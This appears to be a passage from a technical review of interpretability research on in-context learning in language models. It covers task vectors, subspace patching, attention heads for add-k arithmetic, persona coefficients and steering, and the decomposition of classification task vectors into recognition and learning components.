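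One diagnostic from Tang and colleagues compares the state's direction inside the subspace with the unembedding vector of the correct answer. As they replaced more of ten relevant examples with irrelevant ones, alignment with that vector and accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.787. They also compared layers and found that swapping whole states began to work at an earlier layer, in the middle of the network, than swapping the fitted subspace did. They infer that the model compresses task information into a small subspace only later. Another explanation is that a procedure fitted to answer words fails to capture the task in the middle layers and succeeds once the answer has formed.

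A direct check would remove from the subspace everything the unembedding uses to choose between answers, then repeat the swap. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) did this for two-digit arithmetic in Gemma4-12B in *Beyond the Readout*. At layer 43 of 48, they trained a 22-dimensional subspace so that swapping it between two runs would swap the answers. This worked in 70 to 87 per cent of cases. Gemma writes numbers digit by digit, and the unembedding vectors of the ten digits, once centred, span nine dimensions. Removing those nine dimensions from the subspace reduced the success rate to below 1 per cent, while removing nine random dimensions left it between 34 and 79 per cent.

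The 13 remaining directions still encoded the number. When two answers shared their first digit, swapping these directions left that digit unchanged and changed the next one to match the inserted number in 77.6 per cent of cases. Directions that the unembedding cannot use at the current step may therefore encode a later part of the answer, so removing the unembedding's directions from Tang's subspace would not by itself prove that the rest encodes the relation. The removal would have to be combined with a state from a different query.

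Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, used the same patch formula with a subspace not fitted to answers. They looked for directions in which the states for different concepts varied consistently from layer to layer. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, had to name a concept from a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". When they corrupted the words in the examples, patching the subspace near layer 40 recovered 87.8 per cent of the lost log-probability, and recovery declined in later layers. When they corrupted the query instead, recovery peaked at 98.2 per cent near layer 42 and was still 82.2 per cent at layer 78.

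Late in the network, this subspace restored the subject of a prompt's question better than what the prompt's examples had established. The comparison with Tang's experiment is loose, since all of these prompts have the same task and the subspace describes differences between concepts. Xu and colleagues also found weaker effects in smaller models. Still, the result is another reason to look for the task well before layer 30.

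### Learning to add a fixed number

The second experiment does so, using an edit designed not to carry individual answers. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B prompts with five examples, written like "5→8#21→24#60→63", followed by a query such as "40→". The model must add k to the query; here k is 3, so the correct answer is 43. Inputs ranged from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30. A query alone contains no information about k, whereas "Poland →" at least limits the likely relations. The model answered correctly 87 per cent of the time.

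The edit builds on the function vectors of Todd and colleagues. For every attention head and every k, Hu and colleagues averaged the head's output at the last arrow over 100 prompts, one for each query from 1 to 100, and called this average h_k. They added a sum of these averages, v_k, to the hidden state of a prompt containing only the query, about a third of the way through the network. Since v_k averages over all queries, it cannot contain the answer to the current one. The later layers have to combine the 3 in v_3 with the 40 in the prompt to get 43 from "40→".

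To choose among Llama's 1,024 heads, the researchers gave each head a weight between 0 and 1 and trained all the weights together to produce correct answers, with a penalty on the total weight. Thirty-three heads ended with weights above 0.2, and the rest had weights below 0.01. An unweighted sum of the 33 gave an accuracy of 0.85, almost as high as the 0.87 with examples. Choosing 33 heads by their individual effects, as Todd and colleagues did, gave only 0.31. The trained weights also worked for five values of k left out of training, with an accuracy of 0.87 compared with 0.92 for ordinary examples.

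### Three heads out of 1,024

Many of the 33 heads might only signal that the output should be a number. To find those that encode k, Hu and colleagues replaced a head's h_k with its average over all values of k, which they call h̄. This keeps whatever the additions have in common and removes the difference between adding 3 and adding 13. They could do it to every head outside layers 13 and 15 and still get an accuracy of 0.83. In the end, three heads kept their information about k:

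v_k = (sum of h_k over 3 heads) + (sum of h̄ over the other 30)

This vector gave an accuracy of 0.79. When only the best two heads kept their information, accuracy was 0.61, and with only the best one it was 0.21. The single head did poorly mostly because its output was too small. When the researchers multiplied that output by 6, accuracy rose to 0.85. The other two heads reached 0.83 and 0.66 on their own when multiplied by 5, and no other head in these two layers exceeded 0.19 at any multiple.

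All of these tests add vectors to prompts without examples, so they show what the heads can do rather than what the model normally relies on. Hu and colleagues therefore also replaced the three heads' outputs with their averages over k in ordinary runs with five examples, and accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.43. When they did the same to 20 random sets of three heads from the remaining 30, accuracy stayed at 0.86 or above for 95 per cent of the sets. The three heads therefore matter in ordinary runs, but the model still solves about half as many problems without their information about k, so it must have other ways to obtain it.

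### Coordinates for the last digit and for size

Before it enters the residual stream, each head's output is a vector of 128 numbers, and the 30 values of k give 30 average vectors per head. In a PCA, six directions account for 97 per cent of the variation among these vectors. After the researchers projected the vectors of all three heads onto their respective six directions, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.76.

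The coordinates along these directions rise and fall regularly with k. By recombining the six directions, Hu and colleagues obtained coordinates that follow waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 3, 13 and 23, so it depends only on the units digit of k. The same is true of waves with periods 2 and 5, since both divide 10. The waves with periods of 25 and 50 change slowly over the range from 1 to 30 and indicate roughly how large k is.

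Plain cosine waves show how the two kinds of coordinate work together. (The model's own waves have shifted starting points, so its values differ.)

| k | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.88 |
| 13 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| 23 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.97 |

The first three columns are the same for k = 3, 13 and 23 but different for k = 4. The last column is nearly the same for 3 and 4 but clearly different for 3 and 13, so neither kind of coordinate identifies k by itself.

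To test this division, the researchers edited the vector of one head before adding it to the prompt. When they kept only the four coordinates for the last digit, the model usually got the last digit of the answer right, even when the whole answer was wrong. When they removed only those four, the last digit was often wrong, and errors in that digit accounted for almost all the wrong answers. The first result is more informative because a model that answered at random would also get the last digit wrong nine times out of ten, so the second result could simply mean that the edit broke the addition.

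Hu and colleagues ran corresponding tests on the two coordinates for size and on the coordinate with period 2, which encodes whether k is odd or even. Removing the odd-even coordinate hardly increased the errors, so a coordinate can evidently encode a property clearly without being necessary for it. They suggest that the effect was small because guessing odd or even is right half the time. Redundancy could also explain it, because the two coordinates with period 10 already determine the last digit and therefore whether k is odd or even.

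These edits keep or remove groups of coordinates. A stricter test would combine the last-digit coordinates of one k with the size coordinates of another. If the two groups are independent, combining the last-digit coordinates of k = 7 with the size coordinates of k = 23 should make the model add 27.

The waves also mean that a mixture of two task vectors may not represent a single task. Halfway between the vectors for adding 3 and 13, the last-digit coordinates still indicate a 3, while the size coordinates are about right for 8, so the midpoint doesn't represent adding 8 or any other single number between 1 and 30. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), the add-k task vectors also lay in a low-dimensional space, but moving along its main direction gradually changed the added number. Whether a mixture of two additions acts like an addition in between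 seems to depend on how the model encodes numbers.

The importance of periodic coordinates also varies between models. Juan and colleagues swapped answers between ordinary arithmetic prompts using only the 11 directions in their subspace that best matched periodic waves. This recovered 84 per cent of the full subspace's effect in Llama 3.1 8B and 23 per cent in Gemma4-12B.

### Where the three heads get k

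The heads obtain k mainly from the answers in the examples. Hu and colleagues gave the model prompts whose examples used different values of k and measured how each earlier token contributed to each head's output. Answer tokens contributed most, and the direction of each contribution best matched the vector for that example's own difference, such as 3 for "5→8". The final vector isn't a simple average of the five examples' contributions, which were mostly negatively correlated. When one pointed too far in some direction, others tended to point the opposite way, which the researchers call self-correction.

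*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) replaced the states at all the answer tokens of the examples, which made models switch to another task in up to 96 per cent of cases when the two tasks had similar output formats. This worked at layer 8 of 28 but almost never at layer 16. Replacing the state at a single position failed at every layer. Attention heads may have copied the task to the last position by the middle of the network, so that changing the examples after that point has no effect. This timing roughly agrees with the heads in layers 13 and 15 of Llama 3 8B, and with Tang's whole-state patches, which began to work around layers 15 to 20.

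The same method identified three heads in layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B. These heads also used information from the answer tokens, but the difference they extracted was sometimes off by 10 or 20, perhaps because Qwen splits numbers into single digits. Only one of the three showed clear self-correction.

Even within Llama 3 8B, another addition rule depends on different heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines off-by-one addition, in which the examples show sums that are one too large, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The heads that carry the extra 1 to the query are in layers 23 and 26, well after the three heads that Hu and colleagues found in layers 13 and 15. The model may have to compute the ordinary sum before it can add 1, which would explain this order. A subspace taken from those earlier heads may therefore work for "x → x + k" but fail on a closely related rule that the model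 also learns from its prompt.

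## Task coefficients and personas in pretrained models

The edits in Llama 3 8B switched the model completely from one relation or addition rule to another. Setting a mixture of tasks makes sense only if a pretrained model's own states also lie between task vectors when the prompt leaves the task ambiguous, as they do in small transformers trained on dice and Markov chains. Yan and colleagues looked for such states in 12 pretrained models by reading the coefficients without editing them, and they describe this part of their evidence as observational. The closest test by intervention is a separate study of personas, which used a different edit.

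### Twelve word tasks in twelve models

The models come from seven families and have 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The 12 tasks include translating a word into French, forming its plural and naming the country of a landmark. Yan and colleagues estimated task vectors for every layer from 100 prompts per task, each with 20 examples. They measured how much of the hidden state lay in the task subspace on 60 new prompts per task.

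They also gave each task an unnatural variant, which a model would have to infer from the examples alone. Some variants changed the input word, for example turning "table" into "t" or "run" into "runrun". Others spelled the usual answer backwards or in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 to 73 per cent of queries correctly on the three variants tested most closely.

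As noted earlier, the fit to the subspace peaked at 41 to 71 per cent of each network's depth. These are the figures at the best layer for five of the models:

| Model | Best layer | R², ordinary tasks | R², unnatural variants | R², plain prose | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13 of 24 | 0.67 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
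| Llama 3 8B | 13 of 32 | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Ministral-8B | 15 of 36 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 of 34 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

In every model except Gemma-3-4B, R² was between 0.51 and 0.67 for ordinary tasks and at most 0.12 for the unnatural variants. In Gemma, R² was 0.38 even for ordinary sentences with no task, which suggests that much of the overlap comes from the model's large common direction and not from the tasks. Subtracting 0.38 from Gemma's scores leaves 0.32 for ordinary tasks and 0.04 for the variants. Yan and colleagues report the exception without explaining it, but note that Gemma is the only one of the 12 models that also handles images.

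The low R² for unnatural variants may not be entirely due to their unnaturalness. The subspace spans only the 12 chosen tasks, so a familiar task that was not among them might also lie mostly outside it. Projecting each ordinary task onto the subspace of the other 11 would show how much of the gap is due to unnaturalness.

The researchers read the coefficients using five of the tasks. After one example, the largest coefficient belonged to the right task in 18 to 32 per cent of cases, about what guessing would give. After four examples, the figure was at least 97 per cent in every model. After 20, it was 100 per cent, and the coefficient on the right task averaged 0.94 to 0.96. On unnatural variants, the largest coefficient reached only 0.37 to 0.51.

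However, a final coefficient near 1 is almost guaranteed because the task vectors are averages over 20-example prompts, and new 20-example prompts for the same task should have an average near the same point. The rise between one and four examples is more informative. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) describes a similar pattern. Two tasks gave the same vector without examples, but with more examples, each task's vector moved in its own consistent direction and varied less from prompt to prompt.

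A model can also have a high coefficient for a task and still get the answer wrong. Llama 3 8B's median accuracy was 8 per cent, even though its coefficients identified the task every time. The low accuracy may be due to the prompt format or the scoring, since the same model correctly answered 66 per cent of the relation queries described earlier.

### A persona as a task

A chat model can also infer what kind of person it should speak as. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied this inference through the model's answers. Yan and colleagues used the same persona statements but studied hidden states instead, treating each persona as a task.

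Their prompts list first-person statements, such as "I don't really care what others think about me", and end with the line "Another statement about myself:". All the statements in a prompt come from one of three personas: a psychopath, someone interested in science, or an agreeable person. The researchers recorded the state at the end of the last line in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. They made each persona's task vector from three contexts of 128 statements and used other statements for the test. With psychopathy statements, the coefficients at layer 6 were:

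| Statements | Psychopathy | Interest in science | Agreeableness | Projection R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

The other two personas behaved similarly, with final coefficients of 1.04 and 0.90. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the coefficient also rose, from 0.33 to about 0.95. The researchers chose the layer where the personas differed most, which was layer 1 in Qwen. At layer 12, the final coefficients were still 0.93 in Llama and 0.88 in Qwen.

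The experiment's setup largely determines both ends of this rise. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so the coefficients must be equal. At 128 statements, the test contexts are as long as those that produced the task vectors. When the researchers rebuilt a vector from two of its three contexts and projected the third onto it, the coefficient was 0.94, about the same as in the test. The new result is that the coefficient rises gradually between the two ends. For most of that rise, the persona accounts for little of the state's variation. With 64 statements, the coefficient is 0.73 but R² is only 0.33.

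Yan and colleagues also wrote contexts of 32 statements, some expressing psychopathy and the rest expressing interest in science. The coefficient on psychopathy rose almost linearly with the fraction of psychopathy statements (correlation 0.985). Pretrained models can therefore hold states in the interior of the triangle, not only near its corners.

A posterior over single personas would not give a straight line, though. Suppose each statement is twice as likely to come from its own persona as from the other. With 24 psychopathy statements and 8 about science, the evidence favours psychopathy by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 to one, so the posterior would be almost exactly 1. A coefficient near three-quarters is closer to the proportion of psychopathy statements in the list. It could arise if the model treats the list as coming from two speakers, or if attention averages the statements. Yan and colleagues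 don't claim a formal match between the coefficient and the posterior, because nobody knows a pretrained model's true posterior over personas.

### Several tasks in one prompt

An earlier study, *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, found that outputs reflected a mixture of tasks when prompts contained 20 examples of each of several tasks in random order. One prompt mixed sums written in digits with sums written out in English, French and Spanish. For a new sum, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. The researchers call this task superposition. They also found it in GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B, although each model favoured some tasks over others despite the equal numbers of examples.

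Superposition can arise without training on mixed prompts. In one experiment, a small GPT-2 model learned to pick out one character from a string of eight, using training prompts that each demonstrated a single position. When half the examples in a test prompt picked the second character and half the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of roughly 0.5. No single position fits such a prompt, so a Bayesian predictor limited to the training tasks would assign the prompt zero probability. Here too the model seems to follow the proportions of the examples in the prompt.

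The whole-state mixtures described earlier, from the same study, reproduced superposition only in part. When Llama-3 8B received a mixture of the vectors for translating into German and Italian, the two correct answers were usually the most probable, but irrelevant answers together had a large share of the probability. Superposition is also short-lived in ordinary text generation, because once the model has produced the first token of one answer, it tends to continue with that task alone. An edited mixture may therefore be visible only in the first token's probabilities.

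Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found a possible reason why models follow proportions. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and computed a function vector for each prompt. They then restricted attention so that the last token could attend only to the query and one example, which gave a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors matched the full-prompt vector with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding this sum to prompts without examples recovered most of the accuracy that the full-prompt vector gave.

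The weights are unequal, and later examples usually count for more. In prompts where two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one task, the relevant heads attended more to the unambiguous ones, especially when the examples could attend to one another. Wang and colleagues did not test prompts that deliberately mix two tasks, so their result makes an explanation of superposition plausible but doesn't confirm it. In the addition experiments described earlier, the examples' contributions also partly corrected one another.

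### Steering and examples in log-odds

Bigelow and colleagues compared the effect of steering with that of examples in the prompt. They asked the model questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", preceded by up to 128 similar questions answered as a given persona would answer them. The persona would answer "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only made the model say "Yes" would not help it match the persona.

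For each persona they built a steering vector d, the difference between the average hidden states on two contrasting sets of prompts. They added it to the state at one layer with strength m:

h' = h + m·d

The prediction uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the persona. Log-odds are zero when p is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds. If each of N examples counted equally, together they would add an amount proportional to N. In practice later examples add less, so the formula replaces N with N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1.

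Steering adds a further term. If the later layers read the belief from the state through a fixed linear function, adding m·d changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt. The full formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets the strength of the examples. Because the steering term does not depend on the examples, Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change in the prior, the model's belief before any evidence.

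Round numbers show how this works. Let a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, so that N examples add 1.5√N. With 16 examples and no steering, the log-odds are −6 + 6 = 0, and the persona has a probability of 0.5. The table gives the probability for other combinations:

| Examples | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
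| 64 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.9997 |

The same vector hardly changes the answer with no examples but changes it greatly with 16. The number of examples needed to reach a probability of 0.5 is

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

which is about 28, 16 and 7 for the three strengths. This is the sudden shift that the theory predicts. Near the crossover, a few more examples or a slightly stronger vector can turn a persona that the model rarely adopts into one that it usually adopts. The change is steep but continuous.

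### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rarely adopts by default, including psychopathy and narcissism. For each persona, they fitted the four parameters to averages over 100 prompts at 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. Predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. Matching the crossover points is the harder test, because long stretches of probabilities near 1 make a high overall correlation easier to achieve. Most of the omitted strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, so these results mainly test interpolation.

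The formula also worked in other models and settings. The overall correlation was 0.98 in both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.87 for personas that the model adopts readily, and 0.96 for a task in which examples swap the labels of positive, neutral and negative sentences.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula held only for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Outside these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 0.5, even after many examples. Steering also tended to work at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

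Examples in the prompt and the steering vector may act through different directions, even though their effects add up. Bigelow and colleagues also computed steering vectors from prompts that contained examples. The vector's direction changed abruptly after the first example. When rescaled to the same length, the new vectors steered the model less effectively than the one computed from prompts without examples.

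### Adding a vector or setting the coefficients

Adding a vector builds on what the prompt has already put in the state, whereas setting the coefficients replaces the task part. In the example above, an added vector with m = 1 gives a probability of 0.02 after no examples and 0.88 after 16. If all the persona information lay in the task subspace, setting the coefficients at every position would give the same probability in both cases, because it would erase what the examples had contributed. The vector d may also have a component outside the task subspace, in which case adding d would change a part of the state that setting the coefficients would preserve.

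Distance in hidden-state space also means different things in the two approaches. In the small transformers, a coefficient matches a probability, so a fixed step along the line between two task vectors adds a fixed amount of probability, whereas in the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, a fixed step adds a fixed amount of log-odds. These predictions differ most when the probability is near 0 or 1.

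Existing measurements do not show which account is correct. Yan and colleagues repeated their persona experiment in the question-and-answer format with five personas. In Llama, the coefficient on the right persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7 and correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the model's answers. But both quantities rise as examples accumulate, so a high correlation would be likely under either account. A direct test would set the persona coefficients to several values and measure the answers. Yan and colleagues leave steering along persona vectors to future work.

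The right path between two beliefs may be curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2 infer the parameters of a normal distribution from samples. The hidden states for different parameters lay on curved surfaces, and adding a vector moved them off the surface and caused unintended changes. Setting task coefficients could have the same problem, since a weighted average of two points on a curve generally lies off the curve.

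A later experiment raises another question about describing steering as a change in the prior. The log-odds fully describe a belief when there are only two possibilities, such as having a persona or not, but describing a belief about a coin's bias also requires a number for how much evidence it rests on. Starting from a uniform prior, someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 both give heads a probability of 0.5. One more head raises the first person's estimate to 0.60 and the second's only to 0.51.

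Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses to test how firmly models hold a steered belief. Their steering vector was the average difference between hidden states for records with 75 per cent heads and records with 25 per cent heads. Adding it could give a model the same current estimate as a real record. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, 16 new tosses undid the effect, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. The steered belief persisted in Qwen3.8-27B, which replaces attention with a recurrent state in three-quarters of its layers. In the two smaller models, steering changed the answer without making it as resistant to new tosses as a long record should.

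## Searching for better coefficients in text classification

In the experiments described so far, researchers either chose the new coefficients themselves or copied them from another run. In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) instead search for the coefficients that give the highest accuracy on text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Their coefficients are the strengths of two parts of a single task vector, whereas those in the earlier experiments were the weights of several tasks.

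### Task recognition and task learning

A model that classifies reviews from examples has to infer that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative", and then pick the one that fits the review. Horiba and colleagues call the first ability task recognition and the second task learning.

The terms come from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, who separated the abilities by changing the labels in the examples. Random labels show which answers are possible but not which texts they fit. With eight such examples, the smallest GPT-3 model still scored about 10 points above guessing, and larger models or more examples hardly improved on this. Arbitrary numbers as labels have the opposite effect, because the model can learn what they mean only from the examples. Accuracy then rose with model size and with the number of examples. (The two abilities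 also compete during pretraining, according to Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*.)

Pan and colleagues define recognition to include applying what the model already knows about the task. So a model that has identified the task as sentiment classification and labels a review correctly from its general knowledge of language is only recognising the task. Horiba and colleagues define recognition more narrowly, so that it covers only the set of possible labels. For them, choosing "positive" over "negative" counts as learning, wherever the knowledge comes from.

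### Two directions from the label words

To build a task vector v, Horiba and colleagues record the hidden state at the last token of a query twice, once with task information in the prompt and once without. The task information is either an instruction or four examples per label. They average the difference between the two states over 256 queries.

They then take the unembedding vectors of the label words, w_pos and w_neg. The dot product of a final state with one of these vectors is the score for that word. The two directions are

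d_TR = w_pos + w_neg

d_TL = w_pos − w_neg

Moving a state along d_TR raises the scores of both labels, while moving it along d_TL raises the score of "positive" relative to "negative". For tasks with more labels, d_TR is the sum of all the label vectors, and d_TL for a given label is that label's vector minus the average of the others.

Projecting v onto these directions gives a recognition component, a learning component and a residual:

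v = v_TR + v_TL + v_⊥

If w_pos = (1, 1, 0), w_neg = (1, −1, 0) and v = (1.5, 1, 4), the directions are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Ignoring a term the method adds for numerical stability, the components are (1.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the residual is (0, 0, 4).

An ordinary projection makes the residual as short as possible. Horiba and colleagues use it only at the last layer, where the unembedding acts directly on the state. At earlier layers, the length of a vector is a poor guide to its effect on the output, so they weight errors by how much they would change the label probabilities. With two labels, an error e counts as

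p(1 − p)(e·w_pos − e·w_neg)² + ε‖e‖²

Here p is the probability of "positive", relative to "negative", that the unembedding gives when applied directly to v, and ε is a small constant. The weighting ignores that later layers can rotate an added vector before it reaches the output. It mainly affects the learning component and does little for recognition, because a change that raises both label scores equally cancels in the bracket, leaving only the ε term.

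The edited vector is

u = αv_TR + βv_TL + v_⊥

With α = β = 1, u is the original task vector.

The name "learning component" doesn't fit v_TL well, because v_TL is one fixed vector for all queries and cannot itself distinguish a good review from a bad one. In the example, it favours "positive" for every review. With more than two labels, Horiba and colleagues project each query's own vector onto the direction for its correct label and average the results. But the learning directions for all the labels sum to zero, so the average is also zero if the labels are equally common and the projections equally strong. Any nonzero average therefore reflects an imbalance between labels, which is closer to a bias than to a rule for matching texts with labels. Adding v_TL at a middle layer could still affect how later layers process the review.

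### What the edit leaves fixed

The search changes α and β but keeps the coefficient of the task vector's residual at 1. This does not preserve the orthogonal remainder of the hidden state, as the edit by Yan and colleagues did, because the method adds the whole vector u to the state after rescaling it:

h' = h + λ‖h‖ · u/‖u‖

Horiba and colleagues set λ to 1, so the added vector is as long as the state itself. Suppose that the state is (0, −6, 8), which has length 10 and favours "negative". This is the result with the original vector and with one possible pair of coefficients:

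| α, β | u | Vector added | Edited state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (1.5, 1, 4) | (3.4, 2.3, 9.1) | (3.4, −3.7, 17.1) |
| 2, 0 | (3, 0, 4) | (6, 0, 8) | (6, −6, 16) |

The third entry lies outside both label directions, yet it roughly doubles. Setting the coefficients with a projector would have left it at 8. The residual's contribution falls from 9.1 to 8 because a larger recognition component leaves less of the fixed length for everything else. The search therefore changes the direction of a steering vector rather than the state's coordinates in a subspace.

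The example also shows why a small β might help. The original vector pushes this negative review towards "positive", which reduces the gap between the two label scores from 12 to about 7. Setting β to zero removes that push.

### Forty-two trials per layer

The search tries different values of α and β between 0 and 2 and measures accuracy on a set of labelled texts. Bayesian optimisation keeps the number of trials low. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the accuracy at untried points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the point with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far, which can have a high predicted accuracy or a very uncertain prediction. The search only has to run the model and count correct answers, unlike methods that train an edit by gradient descent.

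Horiba and colleagues start with 12 fixed pairs, including (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and then run 30 more trials. They choose each new pair from a grid of 41 × 41 points, so the 42 trials cover about 2.5 per cent of the possibilities. They search each layer separately and select the best pair they tried.

The trials always include (1, 1), so the result can't be worse than the original vector on the texts used for the search. Some improvement on those texts is likely by luck alone, especially when the best layer is also picked. The optimisation accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a set of 256 texts. A single accuracy measured on that many texts has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points, so the test on new texts is much more important.

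### Accuracy on new texts

For that test, Horiba and colleagues fixed the best layer and coefficients and measured accuracy on 500 new texts per task. SST-2 contains film reviews, and SUBJ asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective. Financial PhraseBank has three sentiment labels for financial news, and AG News has four topics. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Model and task | Instruction vector: layer | Original | Optimised | Example vector: layer | Original | Optimised |
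|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, SST-2 | 16 | 11.2 | 79.6 | 13 | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SUBJ | 16 | 48.8 | 67.8 | 16 | 48.8 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Financial PhraseBank | 15 | 13.0 | 56.8 | 15 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AG News | 16 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 11 | 59.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SST-2 | 32 | 0.4 | 84.2 | 32 | 69.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SUBJ | 31 | 55.2 | 61.6 | 25 | 58.4 | 64.4 |
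| Llama 3.1 8B, Financial PhraseBank | 29 | 45.2 | 63.0 | 25 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AG News | 24 | 14.8 | 65.8 | 16 | 57.6 | 67.6 |

Accuracy rose in all 16 settings, so luck in the search does not fully explain the gains. The two SUBJ results for the smaller model are identical in every figure, which looks like a copying error. Without that row, accuracy rose by 1.8 to 15.2 points with vectors built from examples and by 6.4 to 83.8 points with vectors built from instructions.

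The largest gains exaggerate the benefit of the search. The original vector's score comes from the layer that was best for the optimised vector, and the original may do much better at another layer. An accuracy of 0.4 per cent on a task with two labels also means that the model almost never produced a label. At layer 32 of 32, no later layer processes the edit, so a larger α mainly lifts the label words above the rest of the vocabulary. The preference for the correct label must already be in the state. The filter that Cho and colleagues trained supports this, since it recovered correct sentiment labels from prompts without examples. A useful baseline would be to leave the state unedited and choose whichever label word has the higher score.

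The best coefficients fit this explanation. For instruction vectors in Llama 3.2 1B, the estimated accuracy on SST-2 and SUBJ was high where α was relatively large and β was small. Horiba and colleagues suggest that when the correct label already outranks the other label, it only has to overtake words that are not labels. Removing a fixed bias towards one label could also help.

The search improved accuracy mostly in middle and late layers, in both Llama and Qwen 3.5 models. It was less reliable on a harder task, recognising implicit commitments and refusals in financial responses written in Japanese, which neither Llama model officially supports. On this task, Llama 3.2 1B improved in its later layers, but Llama 3.1 8B showed little or no gain at any layer tested.

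### Heads for the label set and heads for the label

The model's own attention heads show a similar division between finding the labels and choosing one. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for it by giving each head two scores. With a for the head's output at the last token and P for the projector onto the span of the label words' unembedding vectors, the scores are

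recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = a·(w_correct − average w of the other labels) / ‖Pa‖

A head with a high recognition score moves the state into the label subspace. A head with a high learning score rotates the state within that subspace, because the part of its output that lies there points towards the correct label. Recognition is broader here than in Horiba's decomposition, since a head that outputs w_pos − w_neg gets a high recognition score even though it favours one label over the other.

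Yang and colleagues then removed the top 3 per cent of heads of each kind, about 30 of the 1,024 in Llama 3 8B, and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 20, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the learning heads reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10 per cent but lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent, so the model usually still answered with a label but chose the wrong one more often.

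Changing the prompts gave results consistent with this. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, the texts no longer had a usable link to their labels. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference, but removing the recognition heads still severely hurt performance. When the researchers replaced the labels with numbers, the heads that recognised the original labels mattered much less.

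To see how the heads move a state, the researchers added the heads' summed output for a prompt to that prompt's own hidden state at an earlier layer. The output of the recognition heads brought the state closer to the label subspace. The output of the learning heads increased the gap between correct and incorrect labels without bringing the state closer to the subspace overall.

Yang and colleagues also built function vectors from each kind of head and added them at the middle layer when the prompt had no examples. Vectors from recognition heads restored accuracy to about the level reached with examples, while vectors from learning heads restored less of it. In the two Qwen models, both kinds worked equally well, perhaps because these models already recognised the tasks better without examples.

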